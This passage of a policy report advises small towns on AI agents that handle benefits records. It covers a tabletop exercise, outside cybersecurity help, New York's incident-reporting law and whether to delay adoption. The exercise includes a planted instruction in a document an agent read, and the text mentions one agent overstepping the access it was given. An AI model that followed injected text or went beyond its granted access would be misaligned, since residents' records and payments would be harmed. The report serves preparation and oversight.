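| 10–25 | At 9:40 p.m. on a Tuesday a woman calls the police non-emergency line. She has had a message saying her support has ended. | Work out who hears about this call, and when. |
| 25–45 | Three more people call. The agent has changed 310 records in the past hour. | The night supervisor disables a test account while somebody times it. |
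| 45–60 | The account is off, but records are still changing. The vendor will look in the morning. | Find out what other logins the agent could have used, and call the vendor's emergency number. |
| 60–75 | It is 6:30 a.m. The payment file goes to the bank at 8. About 1,900 records have changed and nobody knows how many are wrong. | Choose between holding every payment, holding some and holding none. Name the person who decides. |
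| 75–90 | IT finds an odd instruction in a document the agent read on Monday. | Decide whether to treat this as an attack, and whom the town must notify by when. |
| 90–105 | A reporter asks whether social care records are safe. | Write a reply of no more than 60 words that claims only what the town knows. |
| 105–120 | The exercise ends. | Choose three things to fix, with a name and a date for each. |

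The 6:30 prompt is the hardest. Holding every payment leaves thousands of households without rent money even though their payments are correct, while releasing them all sends out an unknown number of wrong payments. A town with a good log could hold only the 1,900 payments, and the group may find out at this point whether its town has a good log.

There is little evidence that exercises like this help. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system, but Brennen gives no results from it, and nobody seems to have published a trial comparing organisations that held AI exercises with ones that didn't. The closest evidence comes from Dallas, and it is mixed. The city's tabletop exercises didn't lead to a quick start for its response plan, but its dispatchers' practice working on paper did help. One city proves very little, but its experience is a reason to include real actions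 in the exercise, such as disabling a test account, as well as discussion. A two-hour session also takes so little time that finding missing phone numbers is enough to justify it.

### Outside help in late 2026

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) used to give American local governments free warnings and help. CISA cut about half its budget in March 2025, and the rest of its federal money ended that September, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The centre now charges for membership, but 16 states have bought it for every public body within their borders, so a town should check whether it is already a member.

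For a local government that isn't already a member of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), membership costs $1,495 a year if its annual budget is below $25 million. One that can't afford this can ask for a free first year. *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*, published by MS-ISAC's parent organisation, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), gives these prices. Protection and round-the-clock monitoring of individual computers costs another $54 to $72 per device a year, or $5,400 to $7,200 for a town with 100 computers. For a town with no night staff, this is probably the best value on offer against ransomware. It would do little about wrong changes made by an AI agent that handles benefits, because they involve no malicious software.

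A warning service also depends on who receives the warnings. CIS says it noticed signs of the threat to the Midwestern city weeks before the public knew and alerted state-level contacts several times, but it doesn't say whether the alerts reached the city. A town should ask its state who would pass on such an alert, and give that office a phone number that someone answers at night.

Federal funding for local cybersecurity is uncertain. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, created in 2021, requires states to spend at least 80% of their grants on services for local governments. Local and state associations asked the Senate for $300 million a year, and members of both chambers introduced bills to renew the program through 2033 (SC Media, *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants*, 2026). State technology chiefs made restoring it their top request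 to Congress in September (Quinlan, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, 2026), and technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking for this in November (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026). A separate bill from Senator Mark Warner would restore the MS-ISAC's funding, GovTech reported in June (*Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC*, 2026).

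The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) does not allow towns to use cybersecurity grants for membership fees that bundle in security services, but does allow them to buy individual services from a membership organisation, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). CIS's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* says that grants can pay for membership. The two statements are hard to reconcile, so a town that still has grant money should get a written answer from its state's grant office before paying for membership.

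State governments may be able to send people, and a governor can call in the National Guard, as Minnesota's did for St. Paul. Both kinds of help are designed for intrusions and take time to arrive. State help with AI in particular may be limited. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that many of the new state AI leaders lack staff, funding and authority. State technology chiefs' main concerns include unreliable funding and the thinner resources of smaller jurisdictions, according to a survey covered in StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026).

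Neighbouring towns may be more useful than the National Guard for correcting an agent's errors. In the imagined benefits office, one caseworker would need more than eleven weeks to correct the 2,680 wrong records. With four more caseworkers borrowed from nearby towns, the work would take a little over two weeks. The towns would have to sign an agreement beforehand that lets visiting caseworkers open residents' files.

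### Must a town report an agent's error?

New York has required local governments to report cybersecurity incidents to the state since July 2025. They must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing an incident has happened and say whether they want help, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting of cybersecurity incidents*. The state must acknowledge a request for help within 48 hours and then give advice as soon as possible, but it has to provide technical assistance only "to the extent practicable", under the New York State Senate's *Cybersecurity incident reviews* (2025). A town could therefore wait two days for an acknowledgement and receive no technical assistance. New York also offers free training for local employees and runs shared security services, according to Route Fifty's *New York cyber law strengths local reporting requirements* (2025).

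The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) counts a network event as a cybersecurity incident if it endangers, or is about to endanger, the accuracy, secrecy or availability of computers, systems or the information on them. Although legislators had intruders in mind, the definition doesn't mention an attacker or unauthorised access. An agent that wrongly changes 2,680 benefit records has made information inaccurate, so on a plain reading the town must report it.

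The rest of the law supports that reading. The same section's definitions of a cyber threat and a ransomware attack refer to unauthorised access or unauthorised code, so the drafters included such limits where they wanted them. The US Homeland Security Act defines an incident in nearly the same words as New York's law but adds "without lawful authority". An agent using the access its town gave it would probably fall outside the federal definition, unless it overstepped that access as PocketOS's agent did.

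Read that literally, however, the New York law would also require a report whenever a clerk types the wrong figure into a database, which nobody expects. State officials could reasonably limit the duty to security failures, and no public ruling seems to have settled the question. British law is similarly ambiguous. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental loss or alteration, which fits an agent's error, but also requires a "breach of security".

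AI failures often have no attacker, so a reporting law that covered only intruders would probably miss most of what agents do wrong. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents, 95% of which were unintentional. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before today's agents, and all came from press reports, which are likely to miss successful attacks that nobody noticed.

A New York town that is unsure whether an agent's error counts as a reportable incident should report it. The report takes perhaps an hour, freedom-of-information law doesn't require the state to release it, and the town can ask for help on the same form. The state is allowed to share what it learns with other towns using the same agent but doesn't have to, so they may never hear about the fault. New York could help by stating that agents' errors count as incidents above some threshold, such as 100 residents affected,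 and by adding a question to its form about whether an AI system was involved.

### Should small towns wait?

Local governments have good reasons to postpone using agents. The five countries' agencies recommend agents only for low-risk tasks. They also suggest that an organisation consider whether it can simplify or drop a repetitive task, since that may be safer than automating it. A town that requires six documents for a fence permit may save more time by requiring two. Agents are improving quickly, so a town that waits a year will probably buy a better one, and it can learn from other towns' mistakes. Waiting also preserves caseworkers' skills, which Mitchell and colleagues expect agents to erode. A town with two IT staff that can't spare the first four and a half days should not give an agent access to benefits records.

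Postponing adoption doesn't keep agents out. Suppliers add them to software that towns already own, and employees connect them to their mailboxes. If a town bans agents, employees may use them without telling IT. Criminals and laboratories can send agents into the network of a town that uses none itself. Delay also has drawbacks, because residents wait longer for answers and some London boroughs already receive large numbers of applications written with AI.

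A town can go ahead with agents that only read public documents, and wait on those that change records about people or send money. The wait should end when the town has stopped the agent in a drill, restored the database from a separate backup, and found somebody with two and a half hours a week to check the agent's work. The staffing condition will probably hold most small towns back, because it takes a caseworker's time every week for as long as the agent runs.
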